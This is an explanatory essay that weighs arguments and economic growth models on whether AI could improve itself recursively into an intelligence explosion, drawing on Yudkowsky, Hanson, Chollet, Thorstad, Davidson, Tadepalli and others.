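Yudkowsky agrees that culture caused most of the change in how humans live over the last ten thousand years. In his 2008 account, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Farming also fed cities, where someone could spend a lifetime on one subject. He doubts that culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because even chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. If an ability needs both a human brain and a human culture, no one can say how much of it came from each.

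He also considers what would follow if culture did explain most of the gap. Learning to accumulate knowledge might be a one-off gain, because a species might gain far more by going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what its members know than by going from 1% to 99%. In that case, an AI that shares knowledge perfectly would gain much less from doing so than our ancestors gained from speech. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought even larger gains. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already passed all the big thresholds.

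### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, an economist, thinks the same history shows a world economy that grew at a fairly steady rate for very long periods and occasionally jumped to a much faster one with little warning. The doubling times below are rounded from his estimates.

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – |
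| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 280 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

If another jump were as large as one of these two, the economy would then double every three weeks to three months. Hanson, who also counted the appearance of animal brains as a jump, wrote in 2008 that the next doubling time would be a week to a month. He expected the change to take a few years at most and said the world would be "substantially overdue" for it within a century.

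These figures count against the view that only better minds can speed up growth so much. Farming and industry made growth 60 to 280 times as fast, while human brains stayed nearly the same. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and we can't tell from the figures what would cause the next one.

Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone has a different analogy applies here too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares advanced AI with the steady improvement of computer chips, and someone else grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true so far. None of these people can show the others that their comparison is right.

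Hanson answered that inventing new theories about the distant future is far too easy, so we should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This concession matters because human intelligence is one of the jumps in his own series. A method based on past trends could therefore miss a surprise of that size, though this doesn't show that AI will be the next one.

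### Civilisation as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has been improving itself for thousands of years without exploding. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A clever human who grew up alone in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". These tools help people make better tools, including tools for thinking, so the self-improvement loop that others expect from AI has been running for a long time. Yet science has advanced at a roughly constant pace. Chollet judges that physics made no more progress from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950. Whenever one part of such a system improves, another part holds the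 system back. For example, researchers now need longer training, and each knows a narrower field. He expected AI to become one more tool in this process.

Yudkowsky's main reply repeats his 2008 argument that the future "contains a feedback loop that the past does not," because past progress did not let people redesign the human brain. Farmers could use a good harvest to feed more inventors, but not to give anyone a better brain. People did influence later brains a little by choosing clever partners, but this was very different from redesigning one.

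Chollet anticipated this, and wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but can't run new physical experiments. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast. He thought that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed them up by a factor of five at most. Both numbers are guesses, but it would be very surprising if faster thinking made no difference.

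The reply refutes the claim that history rules out an explosion, but it also makes history much less useful to Yudkowsky. If no earlier process contained this loop, earlier growth rates can't show how strong it would be. His remaining evidence is the record of brain evolution, in which natural selection improved brains without getting better at improving them.

Yudkowsky also rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress, since the world economy has grown exponentially. But he broadly agreed that science has not sped up much recently, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. Chollet thinks this is because each discovery makes the next one harder, while Yudkowsky mostly blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of combining many people's thoughts. The cause matters for predicting AI progress because AI might avoid human bureaucracy but would still face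 hard problems.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of poor teamwork is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet. Four young chess stars suggested moves, and the team voted on each move. The team played far better than its individual members usually did, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, and he accepted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

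Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, because the brain is adapted to a body with hands and a moving head. On this view, minds suit only particular problems, and general intelligence does not exist. Chollet added that if a superior brain were enough to take over the world, people with exceptionally high IQs would have done it.

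Yudkowsky used coin flips to show how one mind can be more general than another even if none is perfectly general. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule, a formula from probability theory, does well with almost any. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

A program that predicts coin flips only from the counts of heads and tails would put the chance of heads at about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. But it would never detect that a coin was alternating between heads and tails, which a person would see at once. Similarly, people have walked on the Moon, where an octopus can't live. IQ differences between people are weak evidence of what a different brain design could do, because all human brains share nearly the same design.

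Chollet is right that any learner needs experience of the world it acts in. Yudkowsky accepts this and asks how much experience it needs. An AI that can learn to use an octopus's body in three days is very different from one that needs thirty years.

### A social explosion

By 2026, the idea that intelligence belongs to groups was being used to forecast the future of AI. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science* in March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier intelligence explosions were all social. In their account, primates grew more intelligent as their groups got larger, and language then let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy later allowed institutions to do things that none of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what the accounts did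 for the economy as a whole.

They expect the next explosion to follow the same pattern, with eight billion people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem can already make copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. They call the picture of a single machine improving itself until it has godlike powers "almost certainly wrong".

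Part of their evidence comes from how single models reason. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, work through problems in something like a conversation between voices that question and correct each other. When Evans and colleagues strengthened this habit, the models did better on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and models rewarded only for correct answers become more conversational by themselves.

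In 2008 Yudkowsky made fun of the idea that groups think better than individuals. If it were true, he wrote, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. Training seems to have produced something a little like that, but within a single model, so the finding also blurs the contrast between a society and a single mind. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky said it hardly matters whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, provided the whole pursues its goals coherently.

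Holme (2026), an admirer of Evans, is sceptical of the forecast. His friendly criticism, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, describes an imminent superintelligence made of many agents as one of the AI industry's favourite stories. The historical argument also has a gap, because earlier leaps may all have been social only because individual brains could not be redesigned. If so, they are a poor guide to minds that can be.

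### Better minds and perfect copies

An AI could do both things people have credited for human success. It could change its own design and pass on everything it knows by copying.

If better brains explain our lead over chimpanzees, improving a mind's design should matter most. Yudkowsky accordingly ranks better-designed minds as the best use of extra computing power, followed by larger or faster minds, and then by more minds. If he is right, we should expect a somewhat better model to beat a very large number of slightly worse ones, and whoever builds it might pull far ahead of everyone else.

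If culture explains our lead, copying should bring a large gain even if the AI never gets any smarter. A human expert needs decades of education, and the expertise is lost at death, while a trained model can have a thousand equally skilled copies within the hour. Henrich built his model for people, but it gives a rough idea of the effect. With a thousand learners and the easier skill, for which α is 7 times β, the best person's skill rises by about 0.5β per generation. With perfect copying, α is zero and the rise is about 7.5β, or 15 times as much. This gain happens only once, and extra copies then add less and less. Raising the number of learners from a thousand to a million increases the rise only to 14.4β, which is less than double.

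In the model, β depends on how much the learners differ. Identical copies of an AI may make the same mistakes, so a million of them could learn less than a hundred people who disagree. Developers can vary the copies by giving them different tasks, tools or training. If an AI kept finding better ways to do this, it would be improving the process of improvement, and the social route could become recursive too.

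Nobody can give chimpanzees a human culture, or raise a few million people without one, to find out how much intelligence and culture each contributed to human success. A laboratory could run something close to that experiment with AI by giving an older model all the notes, tools and computing time that a newer one has, then measuring how much of the newer model's lead remains.

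## The case that advanced AI will improve itself recursively, premise by premise

An AI that does AI research could improve in a way that neither brains nor cultures have, with each version designing the next. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on four premises:

1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. The gains return to the system that does the research.
3. Returns on reinvestment do not fall faster than ability rises.
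4. No other input, such as computing power, experiments or training time, holds the loop back.

Good's argument depends on all four premises, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine supplies only the first. Thorstad thinks the argument rests on implausible growth assumptions. He is willing to suppose that machines may come close to human intelligence, and most of his objections concern what would happen after that.

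### AI can do the work of AI research

Much of AI research takes place on computers. Researchers think of better ways to train a model, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over this work before chip design or manufacturing, because it needs no robots and AI laboratories can produce the training data themselves (*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

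Some parts of the job, such as judging which ideas deserve a large experiment, may take much longer to automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on this. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt whole research projects in 2026 and found weaknesses in both its taste and its execution.

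Even if people had to do only a small part of AI research, that part could greatly limit how much the whole speeds up. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

How tightly they would hold it back depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory short of good judgement might test fifty mediocre ideas instead of picking the best five. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of AI research. Suppose AI labour is unlimited, but a share *h* of the tasks still needs people. Compared with what the same people could do without AI, research output can then rise by a factor of at most

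(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and Thorstad's arithmetic holds exactly. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, uses 0.61 as his main value.

| Share of tasks that need people | Largest speed-up at σ = 0 | Largest speed-up at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
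| 10% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation. Nobody has measured it inside an AI laboratory, so the limits in the right-hand column could be far too high. But in both columns the limit rises as the human share shrinks. So progress could keep accelerating even if AI never did all of the research, as long as the human share kept shrinking fast enough. If that share stopped shrinking at 10%, the acceleration would eventually stop.

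### The gains return to the system that does the research

A better AI keeps the loop going only if it improves the next round of research. Davidson and colleagues describe three routes by which it could:

- **Software.** AI finds better training methods, better data or better ways to use a model, and the resulting models do more research or better research.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, so the same factories turn out more computing power.
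- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more factories, so there are more chips for AI to run on.

Chalmers argued from history that the gains would not diminish. He suggested that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they could not have done what he did. An AI could likewise become more intelligent without becoming much better at AI research.

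One answer is to replace intelligence in the argument with the ability to do AI research. Chalmers allows for this kind of substitution, and economists who model the loop do much the same. If each system is better at AI research than the last, it doesn't matter whether anyone would call it more intelligent. But this doesn't help the Turing example, as Thorstad points out, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Experiments like those with hyperagents and AIDE² provide better evidence. In these, revised improvers sometimes beat the originals and sometimes only tied.

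Gains can also feed back into only one part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model trained using two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each process uses 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement brings it down to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", though someone watching the first round could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

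They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a fair test takes many. Another spurt could follow the first if AI later learns to improve the other process too. A series of spurts could add up to a long acceleration, but each would depend on AI gaining a new ability.

The loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could improve faster and faster while AI remained a mediocre lawyer or nurse. This makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the result would fall short of an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to far surpass people across abilities in general. Cunningham and colleagues add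 that a narrow system could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, and its progress might then quickly spread to broad abilities.

### Returns do not fall faster than ability rises

Even if AI does all the research and every gain returns to it, the loop may slow down because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Ord's formula for the growth exponent comes from Jones's growth model, which describes this race. Its central equation is

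dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. As before, λ is the yield of extra research effort and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Human research has mostly avoided this by adding more people.

When AI does the research, Ord lets *A* stand for the efficiency of its software. A fixed stock of chips, *C*, then supplies *CA* units of research labour, which take the place of *L*:

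dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, and AI efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time. The doubling gives the laboratory twice as much AI labour, which raises the yield of research by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. But ideas also become harder to find by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 23%, and the next doubling takes 9.7 months. The one after that takes 7.9 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take less than five years.

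With the two numbers swapped, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the yield of research after the first doubling is 1.41 times as high, but ideas are 1.74 times as hard to find. The second doubling takes 14.8 months and the third takes 18.2. Ten doublings take about 30 years. The feedback loop is still real, because each gain supplies more researchers, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Economists look at past research to find out which side of the threshold AI is on. When growth is steady in Jones's original equation, each doubling of researchers comes with λ/β doublings of technology. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every four years and its software doubles in efficiency every two, then λ/β is 2. If the software did the research, growth would accelerate, because each doubling of research effort would raise efficiency by more than the next doubling of effort needs.

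Papers on this subject use the letter *r* in two ways. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent *p*, which is 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. In the accelerating example above, λ/β is 1.6 and *p* is 1.3, compared with 0.63 and 0.7 in the other example.

Several groups have estimated λ/β for software. Erdil and colleagues, of the research institute Epoch AI, studied computer chess, including how much computing power the chess program Stockfish needed to play at a given strength between 2013 and 2024. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the doubling times of efficiency in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs, and argued in 2025 that a software explosion was plausible. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled one in more detail in *How quick and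 big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli gathers the results:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
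| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. The estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and the one by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on figures Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

The data are also poor. For chess, the research input could be the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. The smaller group may have grown much faster because it started from almost nothing, and using it would make λ/β look lower. Researchers may also credit themselves with progress that came from having more computing power for experiments. Erdil and colleagues often could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that extra research effort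 had made no difference. That is hard to believe, so the data are probably too poor to show how much difference it made.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers can't escape these diminishing returns, because the remaining problems would be harder for any researcher.

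He is right about that, but falling research productivity does not by itself mean that λ is less than β. In one of his own examples, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Ideas became far harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research, each improvement would have added more than enough research capacity to produce the next.

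Davidson and colleagues also get about five doublings, using computing power per dollar. They warn that the figure counts all research inputs, including equipment, so extra thinking alone would yield fewer doublings, though they still expect more than one.

Thorstad's figures weaken Bostrom's argument more, because the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. Bostrom assumed that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and concluded that improvement gets easier as a system gets better.

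Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and few people would accept that they were.

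Davidson and colleagues can accept this point, because they already assume that equal steps in ability need exponentially growing inputs. They measure progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. They estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute produces one step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Such steps come faster and faster only if effective compute grows faster than exponentially, which happens when λ is greater than β.

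They estimate that software could improve by about 13 powers of ten before it reached its limits, which would be enough for only about four steps of that size. Better chip technology might add two more steps, and mass production of chips another two to five. No one knows whether four such steps would take AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which was Chalmers's standard.

The estimates of λ/β may not hold for that long. Thorstad objects that Chalmers generalized from one early moment in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy improvements, to all later ones. This objection also applies, less severely, to the newer estimates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to reach the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That covers less than three of the thirteen powers of ten.

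Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He illustrates the danger of extending a curve with a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Ord replies that few people, if any, who model an intelligence explosion expect anything to become infinite. A curve that fits for only a short time can still cover an enormous range of ability, because so much of the growth happens near the end. This is a fair defence of the equations, but it offers no evidence that AI will follow them. The estimates in the table offer some, and they make a period of acceleration look quite possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how long it would last.

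### Acceleration before full automation

The condition that λ must exceed β applies once AI does essentially all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition that also covers the period before that, when people and AI work together. They multiply three quantities, and progress in AI sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which is λ/β in Jones's model. They take it to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
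- How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put it at about 6.5.

Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

As a rough check, they note that scores had risen by 16 points since early 2025 and Anthropic's researchers said AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. They think the researchers' figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

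This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If it were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, so 9% would be enough.

### No other input holds the loop back

In Ord's version of the Jones equation, laboratories use chips only to run AI researchers. Real laboratories also need chips for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Doubling the efficiency of AI researchers lets a laboratory run twice as many of them, but not necessarily twice as many experiments.

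In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other. When computing power gets cheaper, a company's mix of the two should change a lot if computing power can easily replace researchers, and hardly at all if every researcher needs a fixed amount of it. Their estimates ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

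Much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory can train either one full-sized model or a thousand models that each need a thousandth of the computing power. If the small models are a good guide to the large one, the AI researchers can test a thousand ideas with the computing power needed to train one full-sized model. Better researchers will also waste fewer tests. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, the researchers may need all the laboratory's chips for a single test, and extra thinking would not let them run two at once.

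Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in 2025 that size matters. They estimated that better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of what this might mean:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is what the AI can do, *A* is the quality of its algorithms, and *T* is the computing power used to train it. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, from 100 to a million, adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms.

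Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the finding. Laboratories have had more and more computing power, so they have looked for algorithms that suit large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for a different kind. To find out how much chips limit research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

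Data could run short as well. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of the training data probably gives a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic about the tasks that laboratories build for models to practise on, since AI could help design them.

Training takes time even when nothing is in short supply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time, but its gains may run out sooner. A chip factory can start making a new design within weeks, but matching the world's existing stock of AI chips would take about a year, and a new factory takes years to build.

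These delays limit the speed of the loop more than its strength. If every model took three months to train and each was twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise sixteenfold in a year, compared with the threefold annual gains that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could also shorten training, because a more efficient method can produce an equally good model sooner, at least until training time reaches the minimum generation time that Ord expects. A laboratory might instead use the savings to train a larger model, in which case training would take as long as before.

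Thorstad also cites physical limits. The best circuits already use transistors about ten times the width of an atom and overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are serious obstacles to better chips, but a software explosion would by definition run on existing chips.

If improving software were not enough to accelerate progress, AI could also work on the shortage of chips. Davidson and colleagues judge that progress would accelerate with a probability of about 50% if AI improved only software, 75% if it also improved chip technology, and 90% if AI and robots could build the chips as well. The routes they consider most likely to accelerate progress are also the slowest, because they depend on factories. These estimates are subjective and leave out regulation and conflict. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led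 developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### More AI labour or smarter AI

Good's argument was about better minds, but the equation with λ and β describes only what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which AI labour increases without any individual AI having to get smarter.

Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Jones's equation, researchers differ only in how much labour they supply, so enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, a laboratory can't count on replacing a brilliant researcher with a very large number of mediocre AIs.

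His own model has two channels. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can handle. Capability, which he uses in a narrower sense than usual, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. As the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that still needs people shrinks by μ%. An explosion requires two things:

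- Efficiency must improve fast enough: λη > β.
- Capability must improve fast enough: λμ > (1 − σ)β.

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. If AI learned to do every research task but became no more efficient, the laboratory would have the equivalent of at most 1,000 researchers, ten times what it started with. If AI's efficiency grew without limit but half the tasks still needed people, output could rise only about sixfold at σ = 0.61 (see the table of speed-ups above). An explosion needs both more AI labour and a wider range of tasks for it to do.

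Tadepalli then estimates whether recent progress meets the two conditions. For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency at a fixed level of performance by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. The resulting ratio is 1.07, just above the 1 needed to meet the condition.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. He instead uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over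 about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

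He is more confident about which condition is harder to meet. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. By these figures, slow gains in the efficiency of AI labour are more likely to prevent an explosion than the things AI still can't do, which sceptics often point to. The rate of efficiency progress also matters more than any other input. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

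The result for capability may be too optimistic. Tadepalli estimates how research work divides into long and short tasks from 96 METR tasks, which may include few of the judgements that are hardest for AI. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

Even a model with two channels doesn't fully describe an AI that gets smarter. Tadepalli still treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it more cheaply, so Radford's problem still applies within each task. The model also caps capability at 100% of the tasks that AI research involves, so it can't represent an AI that invents kinds of research no human would have thought of.

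Ord also argues that, even with unlimited computing power, it isn't clear that current methods would produce a system that excels at every kind of intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with answers that a machine can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. A labour explosion could then give a laboratory as much AI labour as it could use without producing an AI that was better than people at everything.

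## The case that AI mainly exploits what humans already know

Someone can accept every growth equation and still doubt that any of them describes current AI, on the grounds that AI systems succeed because of the enormous stock of human writing they learn from. Language models learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, so they can connect facts that no single specialist knows, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's disease. But once a model has absorbed the human record, it can only recombine what it has learned, and recombination runs out unless something supplies new facts. If this is right, AI progress will follow the finite-pool curve and flatten.

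Nearly everyone agrees that models start from human knowledge, but people disagree about how far beyond it models can get. Much better evidence on this question appeared in 2026 than in earlier years.

### Ability as content

Hanson made an early version of the case in a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that brains and computers both perform mental tasks by combining modules that each do something specific. A system that is good at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and one that innovates across that range needs better versions of all of them. In nine years of AI research, Hanson had not seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and he had found that getting a lot of details right mattered more. He concluded that "there's no one place to improve" intelligence.

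Hanson compared believers in FOOM to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a single blacksmith forging an industry. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson therefore couldn't see how one small project could improve its software faster than the rest of the world combined, when better software helps everyone else improve theirs too.

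A commenter objected that some great gains came from asking a better question. When Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands before delivering babies, deaths at his clinic fell quickly without any new equipment. The shipping container reorganised world trade with ships, trucks and ports that already existed. These are good examples of rapid gains, but the gains came from existing resources. They also spread slowly, because many doctors rejected Semmelweis's advice and ports had to rebuild for containers.

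Half of Hanson's claim has held up well, since the leading language models have broadly similar architectures and most of what a trained model can do comes from what it learned. The other half, that people would add modules slowly, has not, because a training run lasting months can now absorb a large part of the written record. That is a sudden gain of the kind he doubted, though it draws on knowledge that people took thousands of years to collect.

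### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a reviewer checked whose predictions in the debate had fared better. To avoid cherry-picking quotations, the reviewer worked from one document, the collected debate with later additions up to 2013, and considered only questions on which there was strong new evidence. The reviewer compared the views by how much the outcome would have surprised someone who held each one.

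| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of knowledge, promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or scanned human brains come first? | AI | Scanned brains, slightly more likely | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
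| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No | Unclear |

The reviewer judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky's guess about computing power counted heavily against him. He had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, but from 2012 onwards, progress in AI depended on enormous increases in computing power.

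Seven questions is a small sample, and commenters disputed several of the verdicts. One pointed out that laboratories mostly retrain their models from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view of sharing would predict. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning should not have worked at all.

The reviewer left open the most important question here, which is whether AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, was evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while GPT-4 was evidence for Hanson's because its training used a large share of everything people had written. Since then, developers have combined the two approaches by training a model on human text first and then letting it practise on problems that a machine can check.

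### The imitation plateau

The 2023 essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* explains why models that learn by imitation might level off. A language model learns to continue a text as the people who wrote such texts would have. A larger model imitates them more accurately, but even a perfect imitation of an average person is no cleverer than that person. The model may write in one pass what took a committee many drafts, such as a good encyclopedia article. That is superhuman in a way, but it too has a limit, because the training data contain nothing by anyone with an IQ of 1,000, insofar as such a number means anything.

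The essay allows that a model could extrapolate somewhat beyond the cleverest people, perhaps to an IQ of 240. We can fairly easily imagine a cleverer mind solving familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but it is much harder to predict what that mind would do that no human has ever done, particularly if equally clever teachers had educated it. To go further, the models would have to write a new training set at their own level, and a bigger model would have to learn from it.

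If a model that is *k* times as intelligent needs *k* times as much text to learn from, and each page takes *k* times as much computing power to write, the new training set costs *k*² times as much as the last. For the step from 100 to 240, *k* is 2.4, so the cost rises by a factor of 5.76. The original training set cost developers very little, because people had already written it.

If computing power also grows by a factor of *k* each time, every round takes *k*²/*k* = *k* times as long as the one before. With *k* = 2 and a first round of one year, the next three rounds take two, four and eight years, so a sixteenfold gain takes 15 years. Ability therefore grows linearly even though the loop is recursive, which corresponds to a growth exponent of *p* = 0.

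The result depends on how quickly computing power grows. If smarter AI could increase it exponentially, the extra factor of *k* would hardly matter. The author expects physical limits to eventually prevent this, and admits choosing the assumption partly because it gives an interesting result.

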